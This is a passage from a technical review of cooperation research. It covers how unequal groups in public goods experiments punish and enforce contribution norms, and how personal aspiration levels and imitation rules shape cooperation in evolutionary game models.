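| Same subject | 63.5% | 80.1% |
| Two subjects | 62.7% | 67.2% |

Mixed groups punished as often as uniform ones, but their punishment had much less effect. Their members punished students of the other subject 20.2 per cent of the time and students of their own subject 17.7 per cent. The bias was the same whether the student being punished had contributed or free ridden, so it didn't come from judging outsiders' free riding more harshly. Molenmaker and colleagues think that people used punishment to mark the boundary between "us" and "them". A second experiment,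 in which 276 people judged players from outside their own group, found a bias about as large.

A gap of 2.5 percentage points seems too small to account for the failure by itself. A second difference may matter more. In mixed groups, the gap between how often people punished free riders and how often they punished contributors was smaller, so contributing gave less protection. (Players also received no endowment in 15 per cent of rounds, and the others could not tell whether someone who gave nothing had been unable or unwilling to contribute.)

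Visible differences can therefore help or harm punishment, depending on what people infer from them. If some members can punish at a low cost, people can infer that those members should do the punishing. Differences in field of study aren't evidence of who should punish or who deserves punishment, but they still influenced whom people punished.

### How closely the experiments match the model

In the volunteer's dilemma experiments, as in de Weerd and Verbrugge's model, differences in cost help, and most punishment then comes from members who can punish at low cost. But this agreement is partly accidental. In the model, expected fines add up over many encounters. In the experiments, one punisher achieves as much as three, so knowing who will act is far more valuable. The participants also knew everyone's costs and could adjust at once, whereas the model's division of labour develops gradually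 as strategies spread. In the 2018 experiment, the strong role moved to a randomly chosen person every round, so nobody had the lasting low cost that a class can have in the model.

Nikiforakis and colleagues' finding seems to match the other half of the prediction, that differences in severity alone change little. But their treatment can also be seen as a difference in cost. To take 12 units from a free rider, a player whose points take 6 each spends 2 units, while a player whose points take 2 each spends 6. If people decide how large a loss to inflict, the strong player punishes at a lower cost, and under the model we would expect more cooperation in unequal groups. If they decide how much to spend, the strong player punishes more severely at the usual cost, and little should change. Strong players did punish more, which suggests that they responded at least partly to the lower cost.

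A direct test would use an ordinary public goods game in which each act of punishment has a fixed cost and a fixed fine. Members would differ only in the cost in some groups, only in the fine in others, and in both in the rest, with the averages held constant. The last kind of group matters most, because the model's outcome depends on whether the members who pay less to punish impose larger or smaller fines. None of the experiments described here paired a low cost with a small fine.

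## Which contributions unequal groups enforce through punishment

In the evolutionary models, a defector contributes nothing, so punishers always know whom to punish. People in experiments can contribute any part of their endowment, and when they differ in wealth or in what they gain from the public good, a contribution that one member considers fair may look like free riding to another. Even so, groups with unequal endowments mostly enforce a norm, a shared rule about how much each member should give. Punishment works less well when members gain unequally from the public good. Researchers often argue that inequality makes punishment ineffective because members can't agree on a norm, but disagreement is probably not the main reason for this weaker effect.

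### Equal amounts, equal shares and equal earnings

Take a group of three in which one member has 40 tokens and the other two have 20 each. Every token in the pool pays each member half a token, so r = 1.5. Suppose the two poorer members give 10 tokens each. What the richer member should give depends on the standard:

| Standard | Rich member gives | Rich member earns | Each poor member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
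| Equal amounts | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Equal shares of endowment | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Equal earnings | 30 | 35 | 35 |

A rich member who gives 20 tokens can look generous or stingy, depending on which norm the group applies. The contribution is twice what equal amounts would require, but 10 tokens less than equal earnings would require.

If all three have 20 tokens, equal amounts and equal shares are the same rule. If one member also gets 0.75 from every token in the pool while the others get 0.5, equal earnings require that member to give twice as much as each of the others.

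### What groups with unequal endowments enforce

In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) used these numbers in an experiment in Amsterdam. They first asked 225 students who were not playing to judge, as neutral arbitrators, what each member should give. The most common answer for every kind of group was that everyone should give the maximum, but the share of students who chose it fell from 59 per cent when members were alike to 31 per cent when one gained more than the others.

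The students disagreed more once they had to assume that one member had given less than the maximum. For groups of identical members, 74 per cent of their answers called for equal contributions. For groups with endowments of 40, 20 and 20, equal shares matched 36 per cent of answers, equal earnings 26 per cent and equal amounts 12 per cent.

Another 210 students then played the game for ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In some groups, members could punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from its target. Reuben and Riedl also included groups in which the rich member had 40 tokens but could contribute no more than 20. The table gives average contributions, where "ordinary" means the two members without an advantage.

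| Group | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| One richer, limit of 20 for everyone | ordinary 6.8, rich 9.4 | ordinary 15.7, rich 15.3 |
| One richer, no limit | ordinary 7.5, rich 9.1 | ordinary 15.4, rich 28.3 |
| One gains more | ordinary 8.6, other 9.9 | ordinary 12.2, other 14.6 |

Without punishment, contributions declined in every kind of group, and the advantaged member gave little more than the others. With punishment, contributions stayed up, and in about 40 per cent of groups everyone gave the maximum in at least half of the rounds. This was nearly as common in unequal groups (12 of 32) as in equal ones (5 of 11).

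Rich members gave almost twice as much as the others if they were free to do so, and the same amount if the limit applied. To find out whether punishment had produced this pattern, Reuben and Riedl estimated which rule the punishers had followed. They assumed that a member who gives cᵢ punishes another who gives cⱼ more heavily the larger the shortfall

μcᵢ − (1 − μ)cⱼ

where μ is a number between 0 and 1. At μ = 0.5 the punisher expects the other member to give the same amount, and at μ = 2/3 twice as much. Reuben and Riedl searched for the values of μ that best matched the actual punishments. They allowed separately for people who punish anything short of the maximum, and for people who punish because someone has just punished them. They also left out the groups that mostly gave the maximum, where several standards require the same contributions.

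Converted into multiples of the punisher's own contribution, the estimates are:

| Group | Ordinary members expected the advantaged member to give | The advantaged member expected ordinary members to give |
|---|---|---|
| One richer, limit of 20 | 1.0 times as much | 1.1 times as much |
| One richer, no limit | 2.2 times as much | 0.6 times as much |
| One gains more | 2.0 times as much | 1.0 times as much |

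With unequal endowments, both sides enforced roughly the same rule, which concerned contributions rather than earnings. This is clearest in the groups with a limit, where equal earnings would have required the rich member to give 20 tokens and the others nothing. Yet ordinary members expected rich ones to give only about as much as they themselves gave, although the rich earned almost twice as much.

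The evidence from groups without a limit is less decisive. Ordinary members there gave about 14 tokens. For equal earnings, the rich member would have had to give about 34, or 2.5 times as much, which is not far from the estimated 2.2. But rich members gave about 22, closer to the 28 that equal shares would require. Together, the results from the two kinds of group suggest that people compared each contribution with the most that the member could have given.

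When one member gained more, each side enforced the rule that favoured it. That member expected equal contributions, while the others expected that member to contribute twice as much as they did, which would have equalised earnings. This is direct evidence for the disagreement argument, but it comes from only six groups. When Reuben and Riedl added the groups that mostly gave the maximum, the other members' demands were closer to equal contributions.

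### Differences in capability and in valuation

A member may have more reason to contribute either because they value the public good more or because their contributions produce more of it. Kölle (2015), in *Heterogeneity and cooperation*, separated the two and found that differences in capability help cooperation while differences in valuation harm it. (Capability is what earlier sections call productivity.)

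The participants were 138 students in Cologne, in groups of three. Each student had 20 tokens per round. In some groups, every member got 0.5 from each token contributed. In others, one member got 1.5 from each token, whoever contributed it. In the third kind of group, everyone got 1.5 from each token one particular member contributed and 0.5 from each token the other two contributed.

The high-valuation member and the high-capability member each get back 1.5 for every token they contribute, so even a selfish person in either position should contribute everything. A token from the high-capability member also gives each of the other two members 1.5, while one from the high-valuation member gives them only 0.5 each.

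Kölle's argument is that this changes what the ordinary members' contributions do to inequality. Suppose the advantaged member gives all 20 tokens. The payoffs are then:

| One member has | Ordinary members give | Each ordinary member earns | Advantaged member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| High valuation | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| High valuation | 20 each | 30 | 90 |
| High capability | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| High capability | 20 each | 50 | 50 |

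In both kinds of group, the two ordinary members each earn the same whether both give everything or both give nothing. If the third member is more capable, the ordinary members' contributions close the gap in earnings, so people who dislike inequality have a reason to contribute. If the third member instead values the good more, those contributions open a gap, which gives people who dislike inequality a reason not to contribute.

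The groups played ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it.

| | All alike | One values the good more | One is more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 9.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary members only | 9.5 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 16.5 | 12.8 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary members only | 16.5 | 10.3 | 18.4 |
| Cases in which a member punished someone who had given less | 57% | 22% | 73% |

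Before punishment became available, both kinds of advantaged member gave about 16 tokens on average. Ordinary members gave more after a more capable third member had given more, but when the third member merely valued the good more, they responded only to each other's contributions.

Punishment raised contributions in every group of identical members and every group with a capable member, but lowered them in 5 of the 16 groups with a high valuation. Members of those 16 groups seldom punished low contributors, but they responded to punishment about as strongly as people in other groups. Kölle therefore attributes the weak effect to how they punished.

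An earlier experiment, *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2008), supports most of this. Reuben and Riedl gave one member in three the same high valuation of 1.5 and tested punishment in separate groups, so the order of play cannot explain the result. Without punishment, groups with such a member contributed more than ordinary groups, but with punishment they did not. Here too, people aimed punishment less at the worst free riders. Unlike Kölle, Reuben and Riedl also found that punished members responded weakly. They had only six to eight groups of each kind, about half as many as Kölle.

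The experiment does not rule out an alternative to Kölle's explanation. Ordinary members lose 1.5 for each token that a capable partner withholds, compared with 0.5 if the partner only has a high valuation. They may therefore have contributed out of self-interest as well as fairness, to avoid discouraging the capable partner from contributing. The benefit of having a capable member may also depend on how capable that member is. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, differences in productivity alone hardly affected contributions, but the more productive player still lost money by contributing.

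Neither explanation requires the members to disagree about what is fair. If everyone thinks it is unfair to make ordinary members pay for someone else's large gain, the group will contribute little and punish little even though its members agree. Researchers had to ask participants what they considered fair to distinguish this from disagreement.

### Groups formed to agree or disagree

Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, ran a public good experiment with 192 participants at Utrecht University. They used the same kind of punishment and the same mildly unequal returns as Reuben and Riedl's 2013 experiment (0.75 for one member and 0.5 for the other two). All participants stated what each member of such a group should contribute before anyone knew which return they would get.

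Nearly all the answers lay between equal contributions and equal earnings. Three were especially common, each with the support of about a fifth of participants. The payoffs follow from the rules of the game:

| View | High-return member gives | Each low-return member gives | High-return member earns | Each low-return member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives everything | 20 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
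| Equal earnings | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Compromise | 15 | 10 | 31.25 | 27.50 |

Otten and colleagues then sorted the participants into 64 groups, without telling them how, based on their views about how much more the high-return member should give than the others. Some groups had members with similar views, and others had members from different ends of the range. The two members furthest apart differed by an average of 7.70 tokens in the disagreeing groups and 1.23 tokens in the agreeing ones.

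Disagreement did not reduce cooperation. Groups that agreed contributed 13.6 tokens per person on average, and groups that disagreed contributed 14.2. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.4 tokens to a gain of 2.6, so a small harmful effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. Levels of punishment were also similar.

Most participants held the same views after ten rounds as before, and this was no less common in disagreeing groups. People with high and low returns did not differ much in what they considered fair, even after the game. This similarity seems at odds with Reuben and Riedl's finding that each side punished according to the rule that favoured it.

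Otten and colleagues think that disagreement did little harm because people tolerated views other than their own. Participants rarely punished low-return members who gave at least 10 tokens, the amount that equal earnings would require if the high-return member gave everything. They did punish high-return members who gave only 10, which none of the common views allowed, and anyone who gave nothing. So people enforced a range of acceptable contributions instead of their own idea of the right one.

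How much a group contributed depended strongly on how much its members, on average, thought people should give. The correlation was above 0.8 in the first rounds and averaged 0.66 over all ten. On average, participants had said that high-return members should give 15.8 tokens and low-return members 11.9. Actual contributions averaged 15.7 and 12.9. Unequal groups fell short of the maximum largely because many of their members never thought that everyone should give it.

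This preference lowers the group's total earnings. If low-return members cut their contributions from 20 to 10 to equalise earnings, the high-return member loses 15 tokens and the low-return members gain nothing.

Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, found much the same preference when people could talk. Their participants could discuss the game at regular intervals and reward each other with money, but could not punish. All but one of the 17 unequal groups reached a stable agreement on how much to contribute. Only four unequal groups achieved the highest possible total payoff, whereas every equal group did. Most of the other unequal groups prioritized equal earnings or settled on a compromise.

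These groups had a way to get both equality and the highest total. Everyone could have given the maximum, and the members who gained more could then have compensated the rest. Instead, people mostly spread their rewards equally over the other members. (They may have felt that no compensation was due, since the high returns had gone to those who did better in an earlier task.)

### When members can retaliate

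The strongest evidence that inequality makes punishment harmful comes from an experiment in which people could punish those who had punished them. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflicts and feuds*, found that punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud when group members gained unequally from the public good than when they gained equally. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the feuds cost as much as the extra cooperation was worth.

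In the experiments of Otten and colleagues and of Reuben and Riedl, participants never learned who had punished them. Someone punished for following a rule they consider fair has good reason to resent it, but these participants could not easily take revenge on the person responsible. This may be why disagreement looks harmless in Utrecht.

Nikiforakis and colleagues attribute the feuds to conflicting rules, but they varied the members' benefits, not their views. Unequal benefits also produce unequal earnings, and people may retaliate more readily against someone who is already ahead, even if both accept the same rule. An experiment would separate the two explanations if it sorted participants by their views, as in Utrecht, and then let them see who had punished them.

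## Personal aspiration levels when players judge only their own payoff

When players decide whether to switch strategy by comparing their payoff with the one they hoped for, the same payoff can satisfy a modest player and disappoint a demanding one. Under weak selection, though, the mix of modest and demanding players doesn't affect whether cooperators or defectors are more frequent. Wu and Zhou (2018) proved this in *Individualised aspiration dynamics* for regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their result extends the earlier one for a common aspiration level, but it assumes that players keep the same aspiration when they change strategy.

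### Why personal aspirations cancel out

In Wu and Zhou's model, each player has G − 1 neighbours and plays a game with all of them, using one of two strategies, A or B. Each player i has a personal aspiration level αᵢ and may have its own updating function, which turns β(αᵢ − payoff) into a probability of switching strategy. The function must increase with αᵢ − payoff and stay strictly between 0 and 1, as the Fermi function does.

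The proof starts with β = 0, where payoffs and aspirations have no influence. Players may switch at different rates, but each is as likely to leave A as to leave B and so spends half its time on each strategy. The average share of A is therefore exactly one half.

When β is slightly above zero, the share of A becomes

1/2 + β · [weighted sum of the payoffs + Σ φᵢαᵢ]

plus terms in β² and higher powers, which are negligible under weak selection. The bracket is linear because payoffs and aspirations affect switching only through β(αᵢ − payoff). The weights φᵢ may depend on the network and the updating functions, but not on the payoffs or the aspirations themselves.

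If every outcome of the game gives the same payoff, players with high aspirations switch strategies often and those with low aspirations rarely, but each player is as likely to leave A as to leave the other strategy. The share of A is therefore one half at any selection intensity.

In particular, this is true if every payoff is zero. The weighted sum of the payoffs is then zero, so Σ φᵢαᵢ must also be zero, whatever the aspirations are. If player 1 has an aspiration of 1 and everyone else has an aspiration of 0, this sum equals φ₁, so φ₁ = 0. The same argument works for every other player. Since the weights don't depend on the payoffs, they are zero in every game, and the aspiration terms vanish.

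The cancellation works for each player as it does with a common aspiration level, because a higher aspiration raises the player's chance of leaving A and chance of leaving B by the same amount. It may also change how often the player's neighbours face A, but only by an amount proportional to β, so the effect on the neighbours' choices is proportional to β², which is too small to matter.

Because aspirations drop out, Wu and Zhou could calculate the payoff weights from the simplest case, where everyone has the same aspiration. If all players use the same updating function, the weights are those that Du and colleagues found for well-mixed populations. In groups of three, A is more frequent if

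a₀ + 2a₁ + a₂ > b₀ + 2b₁ + b₂

where aₖ and bₖ are the payoffs of an A player and a B player when k of the other two play A.

Wu and Zhou tested this in simulations with 1,000 players and β = 0.005, using a game in which A should be more frequent once a₀ exceeds 2. They gave everyone an aspiration of 2, spread aspirations evenly between 0 and 5, or drew them from a distribution with two peaks or one with a few very high values. In every case, A became the more frequent strategy once a₀ exceeded about 2. The threshold was also about 2 on random and scale-free networks, which the proof does not cover.

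The theorem assumes that the selection intensity β is small enough for the given aspirations. A β of 0.05 is weak selection for a player who aspires to a payoff of 1, but not for one who aspires to 1,000. In the simulations, selection had to be weaker when aspirations ranged from 0 to 5 than when they ranged from 0 to 1.

### Any network and any mix of updating functions

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, extended the result for two-player games to networks of any shape. Their networks are weighted, which means that some pairs of neighbours may interact more often than others. Let the payoffs be:

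| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | a | b |
| Player plays B | c | d |

Under weak selection, A is more frequent than B if

a + b > c + d

and B is more frequent if the inequality is reversed. This is true for any weighted network, any set of personal aspirations and any mix of updating functions, provided that nobody is isolated or plays against themselves.

When β is close to zero, players choose almost independently, and each uses A half the time. However many neighbours a player has, and however often it meets each of them, about half its encounters are with A players. The average payoff is therefore (a + b)/2 for A and (c + d)/2 for B. All players, including those who are never fully satisfied with either strategy, are more satisfied with the one that has the higher average payoff.

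Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations*, an earlier version of the work, also calculated how far the population moves from an even split. If everyone uses the Fermi function, the share of A is approximately

1/2 + β(a + b − c − d)/16

Personal updating functions change this distance, but not its direction. Take a reluctant player who switches only 1 time in 11 when its payoff exactly meets its aspiration, and an eager one who switches 10 times in 11. With the functions that Zhou and colleagues used, the reluctant player ends up nearly twice as far from one half as a Fermi player, and the eager one less than a fifth as far. (Wu and Zhou had left open whether such differences could change the more frequent strategy in larger groups. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*,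 found that they don't in large populations, either well mixed or on regular networks, although the calculation for networks is approximate.)

Whether players add up their payoffs or average them doesn't matter either. Adding makes well-connected players respond more strongly, because the difference between the two strategies' payoffs grows with the number of encounters, but everyone still moves in the same direction. Under imitation, by contrast, a cooperating hub's advantage depends heavily on this choice.

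### Imitation on all networks of six players

Zhou and colleagues compared self-evaluation with imitation on all 112 connected networks of six players with equally weighted connections. They set b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, and calculated how large a had to be for A to be more frequent. They did this once with the same updating function for all six players and once with a different function for each.

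For self-evaluating players, a has to exceed 6 on every network, whether or not they all update the same way. For imitators, the critical value of a depended on the network, and giving even one player a different update function changed it.

Zhou and colleagues don't trace this sensitivity to a single cause, but reluctant imitators are a likely one. A reluctant imitator keeps its strategy for a long time, so its neighbours have more chances to copy it, and their neighbours can then copy them. Its influence depends on its position. A reluctant self-evaluator also keeps its strategy for a long time, but nobody copies it.

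The comparison covers weak selection (β = 0.01) and very small networks. Zhou and colleagues report the same contrast on large networks, so the result doesn't seem to be limited to groups of six.

The network experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues offers some support for the idea that people evaluate their own payoffs in this way. Its payoffs were a = 7, b = 0, c = 10 and d = 0, with A as cooperation, so the condition predicts a minority of cooperators on both networks, as the researchers found. Self-evaluation also predicts something like the moody conditional cooperation they observed. Players with many cooperating neighbours earn a lot, so cooperators tend to go on cooperating and defectors, who earn even more, tend to go on defecting.

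But cooperation fell to about 30 per cent in that experiment, well below the near-even split expected under weak selection. If people do use such a rule, their payoffs must influence them more strongly than the theorem assumes.

### Cooperators as a large minority

In the linear public goods game, the payoff gap is always c(r/G − 1), where c is the contribution, so the payoff weights are irrelevant. In a well-mixed population or on a regular network, cooperators are more frequent than defectors under weak selection only if r exceeds G, regardless of the players' aspirations.

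Below that threshold, cooperators do not die out. With the Fermi function, their share is about

1/2 + βc(r/G − 1)/8

For G = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, this gives a share of 49.5 per cent, the same as with a common aspiration level. The share rises only from 49 per cent at r = 1, where contributions don't grow, to 50.5 per cent at r = 7, where contributing is in everyone's own interest.

Fixed differences in contributions don't affect the cancellation, because it takes place within each player. In the same example, a player who contributes 2 cooperates 49 per cent of the time, and one who contributes 0.5 cooperates 49.75 per cent of the time. Both rates are below half, and the larger contributor's is lower because that player loses more by cooperating.

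Self-evaluation also removes the benefit of the network structures described earlier. On a scale-free network with a fixed budget per player, cooperators can survive once r reaches about 1.25 if players imitate one another. At that value, self-evaluating players under weak selection would cooperate slightly less than half the time, whether they were at a hub or at the edge. They would do nearly as well without the hub, and if the hub defected, its neighbours would not stop cooperating as a result.

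### Aspirations that change with the strategy

The proof relies on each player having the same aspiration whether they cooperate or defect. Zhou and colleagues also considered aspirations that depend on strategy, where every player aspires to α_A while using A and to α_B while using B.

The aspirations no longer cancel. What counts is the average shortfall, which is α_A − (a + b)/2 for A and α_B − (c + d)/2 for B. Players leave A less readily if its shortfall is smaller, so A is more frequent if

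a + b > c + d − 2(α_B − α_A)

In the donation game, the payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | benefit − cost | −cost |
| Player defects | benefit | 0 |

The first row adds up to the benefit minus twice the cost, and the second to the benefit. With equal aspirations, cooperators can therefore never be the more frequent type. With strategy-dependent aspirations, the condition becomes

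benefit − 2 · cost > benefit − 2(defectors' aspiration − cooperators' aspiration)

The benefit cancels, and what remains is

defectors' aspiration − cooperators' aspiration > cost

Selection favours cooperation if players aspire to a higher payoff when they defect than when they cooperate, and the difference is greater than the cost of cooperating. The size of the benefit doesn't matter, because players receive it equally often whichever strategy they use.

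The same reasoning applies to the linear public goods game, where players' aspiration as defectors has to exceed their aspiration as cooperators by more than c(1 − r/G), or 0.4 in the worked example. If it is 1 higher, about 50.75 per cent of players cooperate at β = 0.1.

Such a difference in aspirations is plausible. Someone who defects to make extra money may expect that money, and someone who contributes may be content with less because they feel they did the right thing. But lowering cooperators' aspirations by 1 has the same effect on switching as raising their payoff by 1. The model therefore adds a psychological reward for cooperating, and cooperation prevails once this reward is greater than the cost, so the model doesn't show how cooperation can prevail despite its cost.

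Wu and Zhou mention another possible exception, in which players use different updating functions for the two strategies. Suppose that at β = 0 players leave cooperation with probability 0.5 and defection with probability 0.6. They would then cooperate 55 per cent of the time even if every outcome gave the same payoff. Habit or shame could have this effect. In both exceptions, a trait that affects switching changes with the player's strategy. Under weak selection, any trait that stays with the player affects switching in both directions equally.

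### Stronger selection

When payoffs matter more, personal aspirations begin to affect how many players cooperate. In the worked example with a very large well-mixed population, if a share x of the players cooperate, defectors earn 2.4x on average and cooperators earn 0.4 less. The table gives the value of x at which as many players switch to cooperation as to defection. The average aspiration is 1 in the second and third columns. The last column applies the formula from *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, without mutation, to players who learn by introspection and so need no aspiration.

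| Selection intensity β | Everyone aspires to 1 | Half aspire to 0 and half to 2 | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 45.3% | 45.2% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 31.7% | 11.9% |

At β = 5, players who aspire to 2 cooperate almost exactly half the time. They never come close to earning 2, so they switch strategy nearly every time they reconsider. Players who aspire to 0 are content with either strategy, but more so with defection, and cooperate only 13 per cent of the time.

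Varied aspirations can change the proportion of cooperators in such a population, but cooperators remain a minority for any mix of aspirations and any finite β, as long as r is below G. This is because a player always earns less by cooperating, and is therefore always more likely to leave cooperation than defection.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* reports a broader numerical check for groups of two to eight players who make up the whole population. Contributions differed between players, but everyone had the same aspiration. Across 280,000 parameter combinations, the share of cooperators never exceeded one half when r was below the group size, but it did in 90 per cent of the combinations with r above it. The other 10 per cent were probably the cases with β = 0, one of the ten values used, where payoffs have no influence. When players imitated each other instead, the share of cooperators never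 exceeded one half, even with r above the group size. All players shared a single pool, so defectors always earned more than cooperators, and players copied them even though contributing would have raised their own payoff.

In these calculations, when r was above the group size, cooperation was highest at an intermediate aspiration level that cooperators could reach and defectors could not. Defectors were content when aspirations were very low, and all players kept switching strategies when they were very high. In simulations with 100 players, cooperation rose only slightly above one half, so self-evaluation promotes cooperation only weakly, even when cooperating is in each player's interest.

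Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that under weak selection, if some players use one updating function and the rest another, the share of cooperators is the weighted average of the shares in two uniform populations, one for each function. This holds for any game with two strategies. To test it under stronger selection, they simulated a five-player public goods game with 576 players, at selection intensities (β) of up to 9. The error stayed below 2 percentage points throughout, and below 0.2 points when β was less than 1. They calculated that the error in this game is proportional to β³ when β is small, which explains why it is so low in that range.

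All players in those tests had the same aspiration, so the results don't show that the shortcut works for mixed aspirations. In the worked example at β = 5, a population that aspires to 0 has 18.2 per cent cooperators and one that aspires to 2 has 49.6 per cent. The average is 33.9 per cent, but the mixed population has 31.7 per cent. The demanding players contribute more than the modest ones would by themselves, which raises everyone's payoff and makes the modest players even more content to defect.

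### When the starting point matters

Without noise, a satisfied player never switches, and the outcome may depend on how many players cooperated at the start. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, studied this for two-player games in a well-mixed population with one common aspiration. In one of their examples, a player is satisfied with a partner who makes the same choice and twice as strongly dissatisfied with one who doesn't. Everyone ends up defecting if fewer than a third of the players cooperate at first, and cooperating if more than two thirds do. If the initial share is in between, the population settles with half the players cooperating.

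A little noise doesn't remove these separate outcomes. As Aguilar-Janita and colleagues increased the noise, the outcomes near full cooperation and full defection moved towards one half and then suddenly disappeared. Weak selection corresponds to high noise, so they could not have appeared in analyses limited to weak selection.

Similarly, the outcome in the public goods example depends on how many players cooperate at first. Suppose that everyone aspires to 0.6 and there is no noise. If fewer than about 42 per cent cooperate at first, the population moves to 25 per cent cooperators, where defectors earn exactly 0.6. But if 80 per cent cooperate at first, cooperators earn 1.52 and defectors 1.92. Everyone is satisfied, so nobody changes strategy and 80 per cent go on cooperating even though r is below G.

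Wu and Zhou describe a case with personal aspirations in which the starting point matters in the same way. Half the players hope for far more than they could ever earn, and the other half for far less. The first half switch all the time and cooperate half the time on average, while the second half never switch. If 80 per cent of the second half start as cooperators, 65 per cent of the whole population will cooperate. If only 20 per cent of them do, 35 per cent of the population will cooperate.

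These majorities are permanent only if satisfied players never make a mistake. Even slight noise would make the population in the public goods example drift slowly towards a majority of defectors. This drift may be too slow to matter in practice. At β = 10, a cooperator in the population with 80 per cent cooperators would switch only about once in 10,000 opportunities. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues therefore argue that such states are relevant to experiments, which end long before the population could leave them.

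### Aspirations that follow experience

People also get used to what they earn, but the theorem does not account for this. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues left such adaptive aspirations for future work, although earlier models had already included them.

*Public Goods Games on Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (2016) sets a player's aspiration between the highest and lowest payoffs the player remembers, at a point determined by a parameter called greediness. With a remembered high of 3, a remembered low of 0 and a greediness of 0.5, a player aspires to 1.5. Both remembered payoffs move towards the current payoff over time. If the player now earns 1 and each moves a tenth of the way, the high falls to 2.8, the low rises to 0.1, and the aspiration drops to 1.45. Dissatisfied players may change their neighbours as well as their strategy.

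Adaptation can make aspirations depend on strategy, because defectors in a linear game earn more than they would by cooperating and may come to expect it. By the condition for strategy-dependent aspirations, defectors' aspirations in the worked example would have to exceed cooperators' by more than 0.4 for cooperators to make up more than half the population. Defection adds only 0.4 to the payoff, so if aspirations simply follow a player's own past payoffs, the difference can approach 0.4 but not exceed it. Under weak selection, this kind of adaptation could therefore bring the share of cooperators closer to one half, but not above it.

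Adaptation can have more effect in repeated games, because a partner can respond to what a player does. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) considers pairs who play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and learn from their own payoffs. As the title indicates, learning with adaptive aspirations helped cooperation to evolve. In the model, the initial aspiration and the speed of adaptation can both evolve under selection instead of being fixed.

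In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game* (2020), cooperators and defectors coexisted stably when initial aspirations were low, but defection spread when they were high. Dissatisfied players in this model learn from their neighbours instead of trying the other strategy, so the results combine the effects of adaptation and copying. These results don't show what adaptation would do among players who consider only their own payoffs.

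## Differences in aspiration when players copy their neighbours

Aspirations can change how many players cooperate if they affect whom each player copies. In *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, Perc and Wang (2010) simulated players who all imitate their neighbours but differ in how strongly they prefer to copy successful ones. Perc and Wang call this preference "aspiration", but it is unrelated to the aspiration level α, the payoff that satisfies a player. Here, players with the preference are called ambitious.

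Cooperation did best when about half of the players were ambitious, but most of the benefit came from the preference itself. Limiting it to some players added little.

### Choosing a neighbour to copy

The game is a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, not a public goods game. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the cooperator loses a small amount, called the cost ratio, and the defector earns 1 plus that amount. The cost ratio is the cost of cooperating divided by the net gain from mutual cooperation, and a higher ratio makes cooperation harder. Players add up their payoffs from games with all their neighbours.

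A player x revises its strategy in two steps. It first picks a neighbour y with probability

exp(wₓ · payoff of y) / Σ exp(wₓ · payoff of z), summed over all of x's neighbours z

It then compares payoffs with that neighbour and copies it with the usual Fermi probability. For ambitious players, wₓ equals u, a positive number that is the same for all of them. For the rest it is 0, so they pick a neighbour at random. (The printed formula attaches w to the neighbour, but the accompanying text makes it a trait of the player who chooses.)

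A fraction v of the players, scattered at random, is ambitious, and this is a fixed trait.

On a square lattice with noise K = 0.1, cooperators died out at a cost ratio of 0.022 if everyone picked neighbours at random, so they needed the benefit of cooperation to be about 46 times its cost to survive. With u = 1 and half the players ambitious, cooperators survived up to a cost ratio of 0.31, where the benefit is only about 4 times the cost. At a cost ratio of 0.02, having these ambitious players raised the share of cooperators from 18 to 87 per cent.

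With a weak preference (u = 0.25), cooperation kept rising as more players became ambitious. Having some players choose at random was best for cooperation only when the preference was strong. Perc and Wang found the same pattern on a random network where everyone has four neighbours and on a small-world network where a tenth of the links are rewired at random. At u = 1, the best share of ambitious players on these networks was about 60 per cent, and the peak in cooperation was less pronounced.

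Reducing the share of ambitious players from 100 per cent to the best value brings a gain that Perc and Wang liken to a minor adjustment. The comparison also stops at u = 1. Since a stronger preference helped at every value of v, a uniform population with a higher u might do as well as the mixture. As with contributions of different sizes, the case for variety depends on which uniform population the mixture is compared with. The simulations also did not include scale-free networks, where the richest neighbour is often a hub.

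### How ambition protects clusters

The effect of ambition is easy to calculate at the edge of a cluster. Suppose a straight line separates cooperators from defectors on a square lattice, with a cost ratio of 0.02 and K = 0.1. A defector at the edge has one cooperating neighbour, who earns 2.98, and three defecting neighbours, who earn at most 1.02. If the defector picks the cooperator, it will almost certainly copy the cooperator's strategy.

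As in the public goods game on this lattice, the new cooperator then earns less than the defectors beside it (0.94, compared with 2.04 each). But the cooperator behind it now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4, so an ambitious player will usually pick that one to copy.

| Chance at one revision | Random choice | u = 0.25 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector at the edge becomes a cooperator | 25% | 37% | 75% |
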